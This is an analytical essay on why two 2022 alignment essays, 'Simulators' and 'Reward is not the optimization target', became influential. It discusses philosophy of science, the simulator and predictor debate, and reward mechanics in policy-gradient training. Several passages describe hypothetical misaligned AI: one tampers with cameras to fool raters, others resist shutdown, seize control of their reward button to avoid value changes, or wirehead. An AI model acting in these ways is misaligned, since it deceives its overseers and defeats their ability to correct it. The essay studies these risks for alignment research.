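# How Critiques of AI Alignment's Basic Concepts Gained Influence Without Counterexamples

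## What is an objection that has no counterexample, and how could one succeed?

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems do what their developers and users intend. For much of the field's history, the systems that worried researchers did not exist, so much of the work was done on paper. Someone proposed a plan for a safe system, and others looked for ways it would fail. Some critics instead argued that the plan, or the problem it addressed, used concepts that did not fit what it described.

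An objection of this kind is a framework-level objection. It disputes a theory's ontology, meaning the basic kinds of thing, such as agent, goal, reward or character, that the theory uses to describe its subject. Two such objections from 2022 had a large effect on the field. In July, the researcher Alex Turner's "Reward is not the optimization target" disputed the habit of treating reward as a trained system's goal. In September, "Simulators", published under the pseudonym janus, disputed the categories people used to discuss language models and proposed that such a model simulates characters and processes. Neither essay depended on a case in which people follow a plan and it fails. Why readers accepted the essays is a separate question from whether the essays were right, because readers can accept bad arguments and overlook good ones.

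### Models, rewards and forums

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) of existing text. It will complete a half-written recipe, but it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer, because text on the internet often contains lists of questions. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, using examples of good replies, feedback, or reinforcement learning.

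In reinforcement learning, the system tries something and a grader, which may be a person, a program or another model, gives the attempt a score, called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the network to make high-scoring behaviour more probable. The policy is the network's resulting rule for choosing what to do. In a language model, it turns the text so far into probabilities for the next token. Reward is thus an input to the algorithm that changes the policy. Whether the policy also comes to contain an aim related to reward is a separate question, and much of the argument since 2022 has been about it. Both essays came out before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so many of their first readers knew language models mainly as machines that continue text.

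The two essays appeared on LessWrong, a public forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009 for writing on reasoning and, increasingly, on the risks of AI. Readers vote posts up or down and argue in the comments. The Alignment Forum is a smaller companion site for research. Only approved members can post there directly, and their posts also appear on LessWrong. Essays on either site can influence people without a referee's approval. Readers apply informal standards, one of which favours a particular kind of criticism.

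### A plan and a story about how it fails

That standard works like a two-player game. A proposer sets out an alignment plan, and a breaker tries to describe a concrete, plausible scenario in which people follow the plan and the system still turns out badly, for instance by deceiving them and resisting correction. Forum writers usually call the proposer the "builder", and one person often plays both parts.

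One plan relies on human judgement to guide an AI that has cameras and controls some machinery. The developers train one model to predict what the cameras will show after any series of actions. They ask people to rate the predicted videos and train a second model to predict those ratings. The AI then searches for the actions whose predicted video the second model rates highest.

The breaker replies with a scenario in which the predictive model comes to understand the world better than the raters do. Some of the available plans gain influence in ways no rater would recognise on video, and some of those use that influence to tamper with the cameras so that they show pleasant but false footage. Because false footage can look better than any real future, the search picks one of these plans and the raters approve it.

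In the strictest form of the game, such a story is enough to rule the plan out, even if it is unlikely, as long as it contradicts nothing people know about the world. The proposer can press for details (which configuration file does the AI change, and how does an attacker get from there to the cameras?), and sometimes the story turns out not to work. In one story, an AI simulated physics at the level of atoms, including the computer running the simulation, which is impossible, but a more complicated version of the story raised the same difficulty for the plan. The proposer can also amend the plan, for example by adding AI assistants that point out what the raters missed, and then the breaker starts again. In a milder form of the game, the proposer argues only that the plan will probably work but has to state every assumption. The breaker then looks for an assumption too doubtful to support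 the argument, or for a step that does not follow.

Thinking of one failure usually takes less time than finding out how an algorithm behaves in practice, and the method forces critics to commit to a specific claim. Critics of the method complain that a proposer who treats each speculative danger as decisive will abandon simple designs early and end up with convoluted ones, when an experiment might have shown that the first danger does not arise.

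Criticism of concepts fails this test because it doesn't describe how a plan would go wrong. Suppose someone objects to the camera plan that nobody can fully control which patterns of thought a training process produces. That may well be true, but it applies to nearly every plan and describes no course of events, so players of the game don't accept it. They also don't accept "Your plan assumes that a language model has one goal, and it isn't that kind of thing", because the critic has not said what goes wrong. Possibly nothing does, since a plan can work even if its concepts are mistaken. Metalworkers smelted ore successfully while chemists explained burning by the release of phlogiston, a substance that does not exist.

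The second reason for the bad fit, which matters more for the two essays, is that the breaker's stories also depend on concepts. In the camera example, the plan specifies a search for highly rated outcomes, so the story holds whatever one thinks about reward. A policy produced by reinforcement learning need not contain such a search. A breaker who says the policy will seize control of its own reward therefore needs a further premise about what it aims at, and a framework-level objection may deny that premise. The objection then removes a counterexample, although critics in the game are supposed to supply them.

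### Broken plans, broken inferences and misfits

The camera story is a counterexample to a plan. Critics can also give a counterexample to an inference, a case where an argument's premises are true and its conclusion is false. Geometry has famous examples. In *Proofs and Refutations (I)* (1963), the philosopher of mathematics Lakatos imagined a class arguing over the claim that, for any solid with flat faces, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is two. This holds for a cube (8 − 12 + 6 = 2) but not for a picture frame, which has a hole through the middle (16 − 32 + 16 = 0).

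The teacher in the dialogue has a proof, and the pupils attack it with several kinds of objects. *Imre Lakatos*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, singles out those that satisfy every stated premise of the proof but violate the formula. These objects show that the conclusion never followed from those premises, so the teacher has to find the premise the proof used without stating.

An argument about AI can fail because its conclusion doesn't follow from its premises. For example, someone might infer that because training makes rewarded actions more probable, the trained system will want reward. A critic can refute this inference by describing a learner that rewards have shaped but that wants something else. The description doesn't show a plan failing, and the conclusion may still be true of many real systems for some other reason. But anyone who believes the conclusion now has to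 supply the missing premise.

A third kind of problem arises when an object fits none of the available categories. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted possible advanced systems by what they would do. An oracle answers questions, a genie carries out a command and waits for the next one, a sovereign acts in the world on an open-ended mandate, and a tool is software that pursues no goals of its own. Forum participants tended to use "agent" for anything that pursues goals, so in 2022 the usual list was agent, oracle, genie and tool. A base model fits this list poorly. It behaves oddly for an oracle, because it will continue a sound physics lecture soundly and a crank's pamphlet in the crank's manner, and both are successes by the standard of its training.

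An object that fits the four categories badly does not force anyone to give up the list. The pupils in Lakatos's dialogue face the same choice over the picture frame, and one option, which Lakatos called "monster-barring", is to declare that the frame was never a proper polyhedron. A defender of the four categories can similarly say that a text predictor is a tool with unusual output, or that the list was only ever about far more capable machines. Both replies are coherent, but a counterexample cannot settle how much a defender gives up by making them.

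Writers' expectations about reward varied more than their categories did. Textbooks present reinforcement learning as the search for a policy that maximizes reward. Many alignment writers applied the phrase to the policy itself and expected a capable one to pursue its reward signal directly, which they called wireheading. Some passages that a newcomer could easily take for this prediction are moves in the breaker's game, and claim only that training fails to rule out a system that models the grading process and aims at good grades. Such a system will score at least as well as the one the developers wanted, so feedback alone cannot exclude it.

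### Changing concepts without a refutation

Alignment researchers already had a name for work on concepts, "deconfusion". LessWrong's *Deconfusion*, an entry in the forum's index of topics, takes its definition from a 2018 update by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early alignment group. The update describes the aim as being able to think about a subject "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". This definition gives an outsider no way to recognise that one set of concepts is less confused than another. Judging that requires the philosophy of science, where the problem is old.

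The historian of science Thomas Kuhn (1972), in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, listed five marks of a good theory. It is accurate, meaning its consequences agree with observation, and consistent, both internally and with other accepted theories. It is also broad in scope, simple, and fruitful, meaning it reveals new phenomena or new relations among known ones. Kuhn thought scientists share these standards but cannot use them to prove a choice of theory correct, because each standard is imprecise and they conflict with one another.

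His main example is the move from an earth-centred to a sun-centred astronomy. Copernicus's system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. Ptolemy's system was clearly more consistent with the physics of the day, which needed a stationary earth to explain why stones fall. Copernicus's system was simpler in only one sense. It needed one circle per planet to explain the rough pattern of planetary motion, where Ptolemy's needed two, but calculating where a planet would be took just as much work. Anyone who switched early did so on grounds that a reasonable colleague could weigh differently.

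*Objectivity, ambiguity and theory choice* discusses a harsher version of the problem. The philosopher Samir Okasha applied Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about voting, to theory choice. The theorem shows that no rule can combine several rankings into one while meeting a few reasonable conditions. If criteria such as accuracy and simplicity each rank the rival theories, the theorem threatens any attempt to combine those rankings into an overall verdict. Kuhn's own position was milder. He rejected the charge that he had turned theory choice into mob psychology, and held that good reasons influence the choice without dictating it.

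Larry Laudan (1981), in *The Philosophy of Progress*, argued that clearing up conceptual problems is central to scientific progress, alongside explaining more facts. According to the summary by Moser (1991), in *Scientific Rationality and Progress*, a theory has an internal conceptual problem if it contradicts itself or is too vague. It has an external one if it clashes with another well-founded theory, or is merely compatible with one it ought to support. To judge a theory, one adds up the empirical problems it solves, weighted by importance, and subtracts its anomalies and conceptual problems. On this scheme, "your account of trained agents clashes with what the training algorithm does" is an external conceptual problem, which lowers the theory's score even if every plan built on the theory works.

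Moser objected that Laudan's scheme is circular, because it defines rationality by progress in solving problems, but judging which solutions are adequate already requires standards of rationality. The objection is fair, and it means that nobody can simply compute a score for progress. But it doesn't affect Laudan's distinction between accepting a theory and pursuing it. Laudan held that in the sixteenth century it was rational to work on Copernicus's theory but unreasonable to accept it as the best account of the heavens. Similarly, forum readers who upvote an idea or borrow a term may only want to see the idea worked out, so their doing so is weak evidence that they believe it.

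In his radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience*, Imre Lakatos (1973) said that every theory faces many anomalies and that scientists rightly do not drop a theory whenever a fact contradicts it. He judged a research programme by whether it predicts facts that nobody expected. Edmond Halley, for example, used Newton's theory to calculate when a comet would return, and it came back on time after both men were dead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a prediction does not count as novel if rival theories or common knowledge already imply it. This is a demanding condition for a new picture of language models, which would have to predict behaviour that the agent picture does not, before anyone observes it.

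Lakatos held that "there is no refutation without a better theory". Laudan's definition of an anomaly supports a similar conclusion, since an unsolved problem counts against a theory only once a rival has solved it. On both accounts, a critic who says the concepts are wrong but offers no others has a weak case. But Lakatos also asked for patience with young programmes, which may take decades to produce a prediction. He insisted, too, that a theory's value has nothing to do with its influence on people's minds.

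### Attention

In *That's Interesting!* (1971), the sociologist Murray Davis examined how theories influence people's minds. He reviewed many well-known social theories and concluded that they share the form "what seems to be X is in reality not X." People notice a theory when it denies part of what they assume. They find it obvious if it confirms their assumptions, irrelevant if it touches none of them, and absurd if it denies them all. The theory should also have consequences for what people do, or they will ask why they should care. Davis thought a theory's truth has very little to do with its impact.

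The title "Reward is not the optimization target" is a denial of this form, so readers have to ask whether anyone really held the view it rejects. Davis described a technique he called consensus creation, in which an author tells a divided audience that it has shared a single assumption despite its disagreements, and then refutes that assumption. Taken too far, this technique produces a straw man, and Turner's essay may have done so, since opinion about wireheading was mixed in 2022.

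Davis took wide circulation as the sign that a theory was interesting, and he looked for what widely circulated theories had in common. He did not include theories that denied an assumption and were forgotten, so he could not show that denial is enough to win attention. Anyone who studies only the two successful essays of 2022 will make the same mistake. A fair test would also include objections that failed, along with dates.

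### Four explanations

If these critiques gained influence mainly through new vocabulary, their terms should have spread further than their arguments, reaching people who reject an essay's conclusions or have never read it. Essays that introduced few new terms should have spread less. Earlier critics who made the same point in ordinary language should have got little response, and the idea should have lost influence when other words replaced the original ones.

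If the essay gained influence through checkable predictions, its supporters should be able to name results that it implied, that rival views did not imply, and that came in after publication. Belief in the essay's claims should have risen when results matched the predictions and fallen when they did not. If most readers were convinced within weeks, before anyone had tested anything, successful predictions cannot explain their first response, although they may explain why the idea lasted.

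An essay may instead have succeeded because it matched behaviour that readers had already seen in models. If so, the early converts should be the people who had spent the most time with base models, and they should cite their own experience more than any experiment. The essay's description of base models should also have become less convincing once most users met only post-trained assistants, unless those assistants still behaved as it described. Lakatos would give little credit for this kind of fit, because a theory can be designed to match known facts, whereas Kuhn would count it towards the theory's accuracy.

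The remaining explanation is the reputation of the people involved, which sociologists have found affects how scientific work in general is received. If reputation was the main cause, readers should have voted and commented heavily before they had time to judge the argument, posts by the same author with weaker arguments should have done nearly as well, and similar objections from unknown writers should have gone unread. A pseudonym doesn't remove the effect, because a pseudonym can have a reputation too, and well-known readers can lend theirs by recommending a post. In that case, interest should surge after the recommendation.

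## What did "Simulators" object to, and what did it propose instead?

janus wrote "Simulators" after long use of GPT-3, a base model that OpenAI had released in 2020. Alignment researchers had spent years asking what happens when a system becomes extremely good at pursuing a goal. Hardly anyone had asked what happens when a system becomes extremely good at predicting text, although by 2022 such systems looked closer to general intelligence than anything built to pursue goals. The essay's answer depends on the details of how a base model learns.

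### From a prediction to a stream of text

Each time a base model predicts a token in training, the algorithm computes a penalty called log-loss. The penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. It is zero if the model was certain and right, and grows without limit as p approaches zero.

Log-loss is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the lowest expected penalty by reporting the true probabilities. Suppose the next word in a text is "tea" 70% of the time and "coffee" 30% of the time. A model that assigns those probabilities has an expected loss of −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3, or about 0.61. A model that puts 90% on "tea" averages about 0.76, because its loss is large whenever the word is "coffee". Training therefore pushes the model to spread probability across the possible next words when the text is uncertain. janus noted that this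 is odd behaviour for an agent maximizing something, since such an agent has no general reason to act more randomly when it knows less.

To generate text, a program draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and feeds the longer text back in. It can repeat this indefinitely. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, so a perfect predictor run in this loop would produce each passage as often as it occurs in the kind of text the model learned from. Within the loop, the model acts as a rule that turns one state of the text into the next, and janus called a model of this kind a simulator.

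### Why the old categories fail

"Simulators" considered whether the model fit the concepts of agent, oracle, genie and tool, and then whether it fit behaviour cloning, a machine-learning term for training a system to copy what a demonstrator does.

A base model given the start of a story about a smuggler can work out whom to bribe and how to get a visa. This is planning towards a goal, so the model looks like an agent. But the same network may write the next scene about a customs officer who wants to catch the smuggler, and either character can vanish when the scene changes. In a base model, then, the trained policy is not the same thing as the agent whose behaviour people observe, although earlier alignment writers had mostly assumed, without stating it, that it was.

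A base model is not an oracle either, since log-loss rewards it for predicting people's mistakes as well as their true statements. janus thought the oracle picture had also led machine-learning researchers to underrate the models, because they tested GPT-3 on lists of questions and took the score as a measure of its ability. A low score may only reflect a bad prompt, since changing the prompt alone could change scores a lot. Reordering the examples in the prompt raised accuracy by up to 30% in one case, and posing a list-sorting task as Python code raised it by 400% in another.

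The essay discussed genies and tools more briefly. With a suitable prompt, a base model can follow a command or do a particular job, but it wasn't trained to do either.

Behaviour cloning comes closest to describing GPT, and janus accepted that GPT is literally a case of it, but objected that the term suggests a single demonstrator whom the copy cannot surpass. janus offered the Decision Transformer as a counterexample to the inference that a model that learns by imitation can do no better than what it imitates. The Decision Transformer learns to predict which actions go with which outcomes. After training on random behaviour, it can produce far better behaviour when asked to continue from a good outcome.

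### Simulator and simulacrum

In "Simulators", janus argued that people who say GPT got a question wrong are confusing the model with something that appears in the text. The essay calls the model the simulator, and calls whatever answers the question in the text a simulacrum. The simulator corresponds to the laws of physics, and the simulacrum to a student taking an exam. When a student fails, nobody concludes that the laws of physics failed to master the course, since another student may pass under the same laws.

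Scott Alexander gives an example in *Janus Simulators*, his summary of the essay. When a chatbot tells a user that it likes them, the network has predicted what a certain character would reply, so the statement is neither the network's sincere opinion nor its lie. If the character had been Darth Vader, the reply would have been a threat.

This distinction splits "Is GPT an agent?" into two questions. Some simulacra, such as the smuggler, are agents, and others, such as a weather report, are not. Whether the network is an agent is a separate question. The analogy is imperfect, as janus acknowledged. The laws of physics contain no chemistry notes for the student to use, but a language model's parameters store much knowledge that its characters can draw on.

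janus also proposed a "prediction orthogonality thesis". It holds that a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any goals and any degree of competence, up to the limit of the model's own power. The thesis combines the older orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, with the assumption that agents are predictable. A better predictor is also better at predicting fools. A model that has become very good at predicting chess games should expect a beginner to blunder, and should write the blunder down. Improvement at prediction therefore need not make the network, or any of its characters, better at pursuing goals.

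This is a modest claim about what is possible. It leaves open which characters will appear, so the model could simulate a ruthless strategist or a harmless character. But many stories about how AI fails go from "this system is very capable" to "this system is pursuing a goal" without further argument. Under this claim, anyone who makes that step has to explain which goal-directed character is active and why.

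### What an agent that valued prediction would do

janus argued against defending the agent category by describing the model as an agent with one unusual goal. The writer Gwern Branwen had remarked that anyone who uses GPT for long enough begins to see it as an agent that cares only about playing roles. janus compared this to calling physics an agent that cares only about obeying its own laws, and argued that an agent that valued correct predictions would try to get more of them by steering the text towards something easy to predict, improving itself if it could, and resisting shutdown. Training gives a base model no incentive to do any of this.

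During training, the model's predictions don't affect the text it is given next, which comes from the document as written. In the earlier example, suppose that stories about coffee are easier to predict than stories about tea. Moving ten points of probability from "tea" to "coffee" raises the expected loss on that token from about 0.61 to 0.63 and doesn't make the rest of the document any easier to predict, so training discourages the change.

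A base model in training has to predict the hard parts of its data, but a system that chooses its own material can avoid them. In a generative adversarial network, one network makes images and a second tries to tell them from real ones. janus described such a system that drew anime characters and always posed them with their hands hidden. Hands are hard to draw, and the second network judged only the finished pictures, so hiding the hands was a good strategy.

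This is the sharpest claim in the essay because the two descriptions lead to different expectations. But it is a claim about incentives, and it depends on janus's stated assumption that the model is inner-aligned, meaning that the trained network still aims at prediction in new situations and has not picked up some other aim that happened to produce good predictions during training. If the assumption fails, the network could have preferences about almost anything.

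Training is also less short-sighted than the argument suggests. In a transformer, the type of network behind GPT, the computation at each position can use results from earlier positions. Training therefore shapes the earlier computation partly to help predict later tokens, as janus admitted in a footnote. The evaluation researcher Beth Barnes made the same point in *‘simulator’ framing and confusions about LLMs*, published by January 2023. A comment on that post added that a model may even put less computation into predicting the current token to leave capacity for preparing later ones. But the model still gains nothing by outputting a worse estimate of the current token than the best one it has computed. Another commenter described the model's actions, but not its perception, as short-sighted, and janus's argument depends only on the actions being short-sighted.

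A more serious problem arises if a model's output ends up in later training data. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* (Jan Kulveit and rosehadshar, 2023) gave the example of a model that produces a good explanation of a formula. People copy the explanation into papers and blogs, and the next model trains on those pages. If the next model contains the computation that produced the explanation, training will reinforce it, because it now predicts real text. The world's text can move towards the model's predictions in this way even if the model doesn't have a goal. A later workshop paper by Kulveit, *Bridging Predictive Minds*, concluded that language models still lacked a tight loop between acting and perceiving the results.

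The argument fails entirely for reinforcement learning, where a grader scores text the model itself has produced, so the consequences of the model's output do affect training. janus asked how such training would change a simulator but left the question open.

### The argument over the word "simulation"

In 2024, *LLMs cannot usefully be moral patients* said that its author had yet to see anyone disagree with "Simulators". A commenter named four people who had: Barnes, Alex Turner, Ryan Greenblatt and Oliver Habryka, who leads the team that runs LessWrong.

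Habryka made the most sweeping objection, as he thought the essay's core thesis was wrong. He was writing for LessWrong's annual review of posts from 2022, in which users vote on posts at least a year after publication. To him, a simulator predicts a system by working out how it changes from one moment to the next and applying those changes step by step. He doubted that GPT-4 predicts text this way.

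His test case was a hash followed by its pre-image, the text it was computed from. A hash function turns text into a short scrambled string that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Someone who posts a hash followed by its text started with the text, computed the hash, and then pasted the hash first. A model reading from left to right also processes the hash first. Re-enacting the writer's steps in that order would not help it, because the writer never went from hash to text.

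Habryka took the core of this objection from Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). Yudkowsky pointed out that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. A person can multiply two large primes and post the product followed by the factors, but a model that predicts the factors has to factor the product. Similarly, a mind that can predict exactly which mistakes someone will make need not be prone to them. One commenter replied that what perfect performance on a training objective would require tells us little about what a limited model will learn, just as trying to predict lottery numbers tells us little about the people who try.

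Another commenter used the hash to distinguish prediction from simulation more clearly. A system trying to produce a coherent document could secretly choose a phrase, compute its hash, and write the hash followed by the phrase. A GPT model will instead write a random string followed by unrelated text. Training doesn't reward it for doing better, because the hash in a training document comes from a phrase the document's author chose, not one the model chose.

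Zack Davis, another LessWrong writer, agreed with Habryka that language models are predictors and probably don't work by stepping a simulation forward, but he thought this objection missed the point. He suggested that even with a made-up word in place of "simulator", the essay would still describe the most surprising development in AI in years, a system that copies intelligence from data and fits none of Bostrom's categories. Habryka was happy to say "prediction objective" instead, but he replied that most of the essay's sentences would then stop making sense, and he quoted several about processes evolving through time.

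Charlie Steiner answered that the sentences do make sense if the thing evolving is the text. On his reading, the state of the simulated world is the string of tokens so far, and the model is the rule that extends it. The essay would be wrong if it meant that the model keeps an internal picture of the physical Earth and runs it forward, but Steiner did not read it that way. He is right about most of the essay, and the hash example doesn't count against his reading, because he makes no claim about how the network computes each token.

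But this makes the thesis much weaker. Habryka asked what it then rules out, since almost any system that works in steps would count as a simulator, including AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. Steiner replied that nobody can give AlphaZero the first twenty moves of a Magnus Carlsen game and have it continue like Carlsen. AlphaZero learned to play winning moves, whereas a predictor learns to continue as whoever is playing would. That is a real difference, but the word "predictor" captures it just as well. Steiner conceded that the simulator picture is no more accurate than thinking about next-token prediction, and said it is useful because it packs several ideas into one word.

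Habryka also reported seeing readers wrongly conclude that base models cannot be aware of their own situation, that a model of human text cannot become superhuman at any task, and that scaling such models up is safe because it only yields more faithful simulations. The essay's discussion of behaviour cloning contradicts the second conclusion, and its assumption of inner alignment should have prevented the third. But readers were not entirely to blame for the confusion. The essay defined simulation as the imitation of a real-world process over time, and LessWrong's topic page on the theory described what a model learns as the mechanics of our world, which even people sympathetic to the essay called an overclaim.

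### Good predictors that write badly

Greenblatt (2023), in *Two problems with 'Simulators' as a frame*, raised two more specific objections. The first is that no single simulation corresponds to what the model does. He gave a model the opening of a news story in which the politician John McCain is seen tending bar at a seedy nightclub. The model assigned about 90% probability to the story being from the satirical newspaper *The Onion*, but it presumably could not identify the writer or the publication date. Its prediction averages over these possibilities. Defenders replied in the comments that they had always pictured a range of possible worlds that narrows as the text grows. Greenblatt accepted this as the correct reading of the essay but objected that people don't normally use "simulation" that way.

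The second objection is more serious because it is a counterexample to one of the essay's inferences. janus had argued that as a model gets better at prediction, the text it generates becomes harder to distinguish from real text. Greenblatt imagined a good model modified to give a 1% probability, at every step, to a special token that never appears in its training data. This adds only −ln 0.99, or about 0.01, to the loss on each token. But in a generated passage of 1,000 tokens, the special token has a 99.996% chance of appearing at least once. After it appears, the model could do anything, because its training never included text containing that token.

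In another of his examples, the loss does not rise. Suppose every document begins with a hash of the words that follow it. The model cannot produce a matching pair, but it can easily check whether a given pair matches. It can therefore tell real documents from its own output, and behave normally on real documents but arbitrarily on text it wrote itself.

Greenblatt noted that neither example applies to a perfect predictor, so the essay's inference holds in the limit of perfect prediction. It fails for every model anyone will build, because small errors on single tokens add up over a long text. He thought the limit was not worth studying, since the world would have changed radically long before anyone reached it. He also reported that models of the time often fell into repetitive loops when generating freely, though he wasn't sure this was the same problem.

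Barnes was concerned with how people used the idea, though she warned that she might be describing views nobody quite held. She had met people who imagined prompting a very strong model with the screen of a particular computer and reading that computer's passwords in the output. But a prompt has a correct continuation only if that exact text was in the training data. Otherwise, the best guess is whatever would have followed the text if it had been included. If the prompt describes an expensive experiment that nobody has run, that might be a made-up result.

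Barnes also described models that answer questions about a blog post when the prompt contains only its title. One person had told her that no training could teach a model to distinguish this from having the post in the prompt, since it simulates someone reading a page in both cases. She thought this was wrong, because copying a quotation from earlier in the text and inventing one are different computations, and it would be surprising if nobody could tell which was happening. This error comes from the simulator picture, which leads people to think about the character instead of the network.

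*You're not a simulation, 'cause you're hallucinating* (February 2023) describes a case in which the simulator and predictor views lead to different forecasts. The author asked a model for reviews of films that do not exist, written by fictional characters known for their honesty. On the simulator view, an honest character should admit to not having heard of the film. The model wrote the reviews, as one would expect from a predictor trained on many reviews and few such admissions. A defender could reply that the model was simulating a world in which the film exists. That may be true, but if the simulator view is compatible with either result, neither result is evidence for it.

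Barnes's most important doubt was about the distinction between the network and the characters it simulates. A network that has learned enough about language models might predict text better by treating the text as the output of a system trying to maximize its own predictive accuracy. The network would then be simulating the kind of agent that janus had argued it was not. Barnes called this speculative, but it shows how the distinction could fail even with the same training objective.

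### What the critics left standing

janus later wrote that the essay mostly makes "obvious and uncontroversial" points, and that people who found it controversial had mostly misread it. Greenblatt's counterexample is an exception, since it contradicts something the essay plainly states. On the categories, though, the critics largely agreed with janus. Greenblatt accepted that agent, oracle, genie and tool do not properly describe models trained to predict. Turner complained that talk of simulation gives people a false sense of understanding, and cited the finding that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". Yet he credited the essay with exposing a huge miss in earlier speculation about oracles and agents. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher whose own work used "predictor" partly for reasons like Greenblatt's, called the disagreement mainly one of terminology.

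A comment on Greenblatt's post pointed out that the case in "Simulators" against the oracle category no longer applies to ChatGPT, which after fine-tuning looks very much like an oracle. Davis held that the assistant is itself a simulacrum and so should not be confused with the model that produces it. Anthropic researchers still use this distinction. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) credit janus among several earlier writers and separate the language model from the Assistant, the character that post-training selects and refines. They leave open whether the model merely computes what that character would plausibly do, or has aims of its own and plays the character to serve them. "Simulators" had set this question aside by assuming inner alignment.

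## What did "Reward is not the optimization target" argue?

"Simulators" left open how reinforcement learning would change a model. Alex Turner had written about that kind of training in *Reward is not the optimization target*, published on 25 July 2022 after many conversations with another researcher, Quintin Pope. Turner reported that he had held the view the essay attacks even though he had a doctorate in reinforcement learning theory.

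The essay opens by quoting a standard textbook's description of reinforcement learning as learning what to do "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". Turner thought many people took this to describe the trained network and expected very capable policies to be what he called reward optimizers. A reward optimizer gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. In Turner's example, eating pizza triggers a reward signal in the brain, and a reward optimizer would choose the signal without the pizza over the pizza without the signal. The definition concerns only what the agent chooses, so an agent can meet it without explicitly representing reward.

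The essay makes three claims, although Turner numbered only two of them at the time. One is that an agent trained with reward does not by definition want reward, so anyone who says it does needs an argument. Another is that a reward function is a reinforcement schedule, which determines what behaviour training strengthens and by how much. People usually read it instead as a statement of goals, in which the numbers measure how good each outcome is. That reading is hard to reconcile with reward shaping, the common practice of giving small rewards for steps towards a goal, such as a robot approaching a piece of trash, even though nobody values those steps in themselves.

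Turner's remaining claim is a prediction that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning (the kind that uses large neural networks) would not come to value reward primarily, though they might value it somewhat. This prediction could be false even if the other two claims are true.

### What reward does in an update

Turner bases his argument on how policy gradient methods work. They adjust a policy's parameters to make rewarded actions more probable. In the simplest version, the policy has two possible actions, A and B, and its parameters are one number for each action, called a logit, rather than the weights of a neural network. An action's probability is e raised to the power of its logit, divided by the sum of this value for both actions. Both logits start at 0, so each action has a probability of 0.5.

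The policy draws an action at random according to these probabilities, and a grader returns a reward R. The algorithm then applies two rules, where α is the learning rate and p is the current probability of the action whose logit is changing:

chosen action: new logit = old logit + α × R × (1 − p)

other action: new logit = old logit − α × R × p

Suppose the policy draws A, the reward is 1 and the learning rate is 0.5. A's logit rises by 0.5 × 1 × 0.5, to 0.25, and B's falls to −0.25. A's new probability is e^0.25 / (e^0.25 + e^−0.25), or about 0.62.

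Reward is only a multiplier in this calculation. A reward of 2 would have doubled the change and raised A's probability to 0.73, a reward of 0 would have changed nothing, and a reward of −1 would have lowered it to 0.38. Many versions first subtract a baseline, such as the average reward so far. If A always receives a reward of 1 and the average has reached 1, the multiplier is zero and learning stops, even though the agent still receives the same reward.

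The same principle applies to a neural network. The algorithm works out which small change to the parameters would most increase the probability of the action taken, and multiplies that change by the reward. In the comments on *Reward is not the optimization target*, a reader insisted that reinforcement learning agents must optimize for reward by definition. Turner replied with the formula for a whole sequence of actions, in which the total reward, R, multiplies the sum of these changes. The formula specifies how the parameters change, but it doesn't instruct the policy to seek R, and the policy need not even receive R as an input.

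Turner proposed replacing the word "reward", which suggests something pleasant, with "cognition-updater", because it is then less obvious why an agent would want more of it.

### Trash collectors and reward seekers

In the essay's main example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. The robot might have a policy that recognises trash and wants it in the can, or one that wants the person to press the button and has worked out that binning trash brings this about. The two policies behave identically as long as the person presses the button exactly when trash goes in. If each starts with a 0.5 probability of picking up a piece of trash, and each picks it up and earns a reward of 1, the update above raises both probabilities to 0.62, so the reward doesn't favour one motive over the other.

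How an update changes a network's parameters depends on the computations that produced the action. Turner therefore thought training would tend to strengthen whatever motive was already at work. Someone who goes out for pizza thinking about friends and the nearby restaurant becomes more likely to have those thoughts again, while someone who goes thinking about how rewarding the pizza will be becomes more inclined to act for reward. Turner accepted that the second case could produce a reward optimizer, but saw no reason to expect an agent to start out acting on thoughts of reward.

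The policies behave differently once the robot can press the button itself. Suppose the trash collector has a 0.1% chance of pressing it on each occasion. Over 100 occasions, there is about a 90% chance that it never does, and the algorithm cannot reinforce an action that never happened. If it does press once and earns a reward of 1, the same rules raise the probability of pressing from 0.1% to about 0.27%. Each further press makes the next more likely, so an early accidental press could lead to a habit.

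Turner's answer was to keep the button away from the robot until it can predict what pressing it would do. A robot that wants trash collected and understands its own training will see that pressing the button would teach it to care about the button. Less trash would then get collected, so the robot decides not to press it. Turner thought this reasoning would hold for most goals an agent might have.

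People could still lose control of a robot that doesn't care about reward at all. Pope remarked that such a robot would probably still want control of the button, so that nobody could use it to change the robot's values.

Turner also cited people as evidence, since most of them learn to care about things like dogs and don't devote their lives to stimulating their own reward circuits. But he weakened this evidence in a footnote, where he guessed that most people, offered pizza without pleasure or pleasure without pizza, would take the pleasure. If pleasure is the brain's reward, they would be choosing what a reward optimizer would choose. Turner did not think pleasure and reward were the same, but he said he didn't know how they were related, which leaves the human case unclear.

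Turner also considered whether an agent might think about reward from the start, so that training reinforces those thoughts. He replied with the example of a robot that puts away trash in a blue room. Nobody expects the robot to reason early on that tidying will lead to the wall being blue, and he saw no more reason to expect it to reason about reward. This argument is fair for a network that starts from random parameters, but a language model has been trained on a great deal of text about reward before its reinforcement learning begins. Turner acknowledged in the essay that he had not analysed that case, and he later withdrew the argument for such models.

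### "But we select for high reward"

Turner argued that the products of a process don't necessarily pursue what the process selects for. Evolution selected for inclusive genetic fitness, meaning success at passing on one's genes, including through relatives. It produced people, who pursue food, sex, friendship and much else, but don't generally try to maximize their genetic fitness. Similarly, training that selects for high scores need not favour agents that try to score well, though many readers will still feel that it must.

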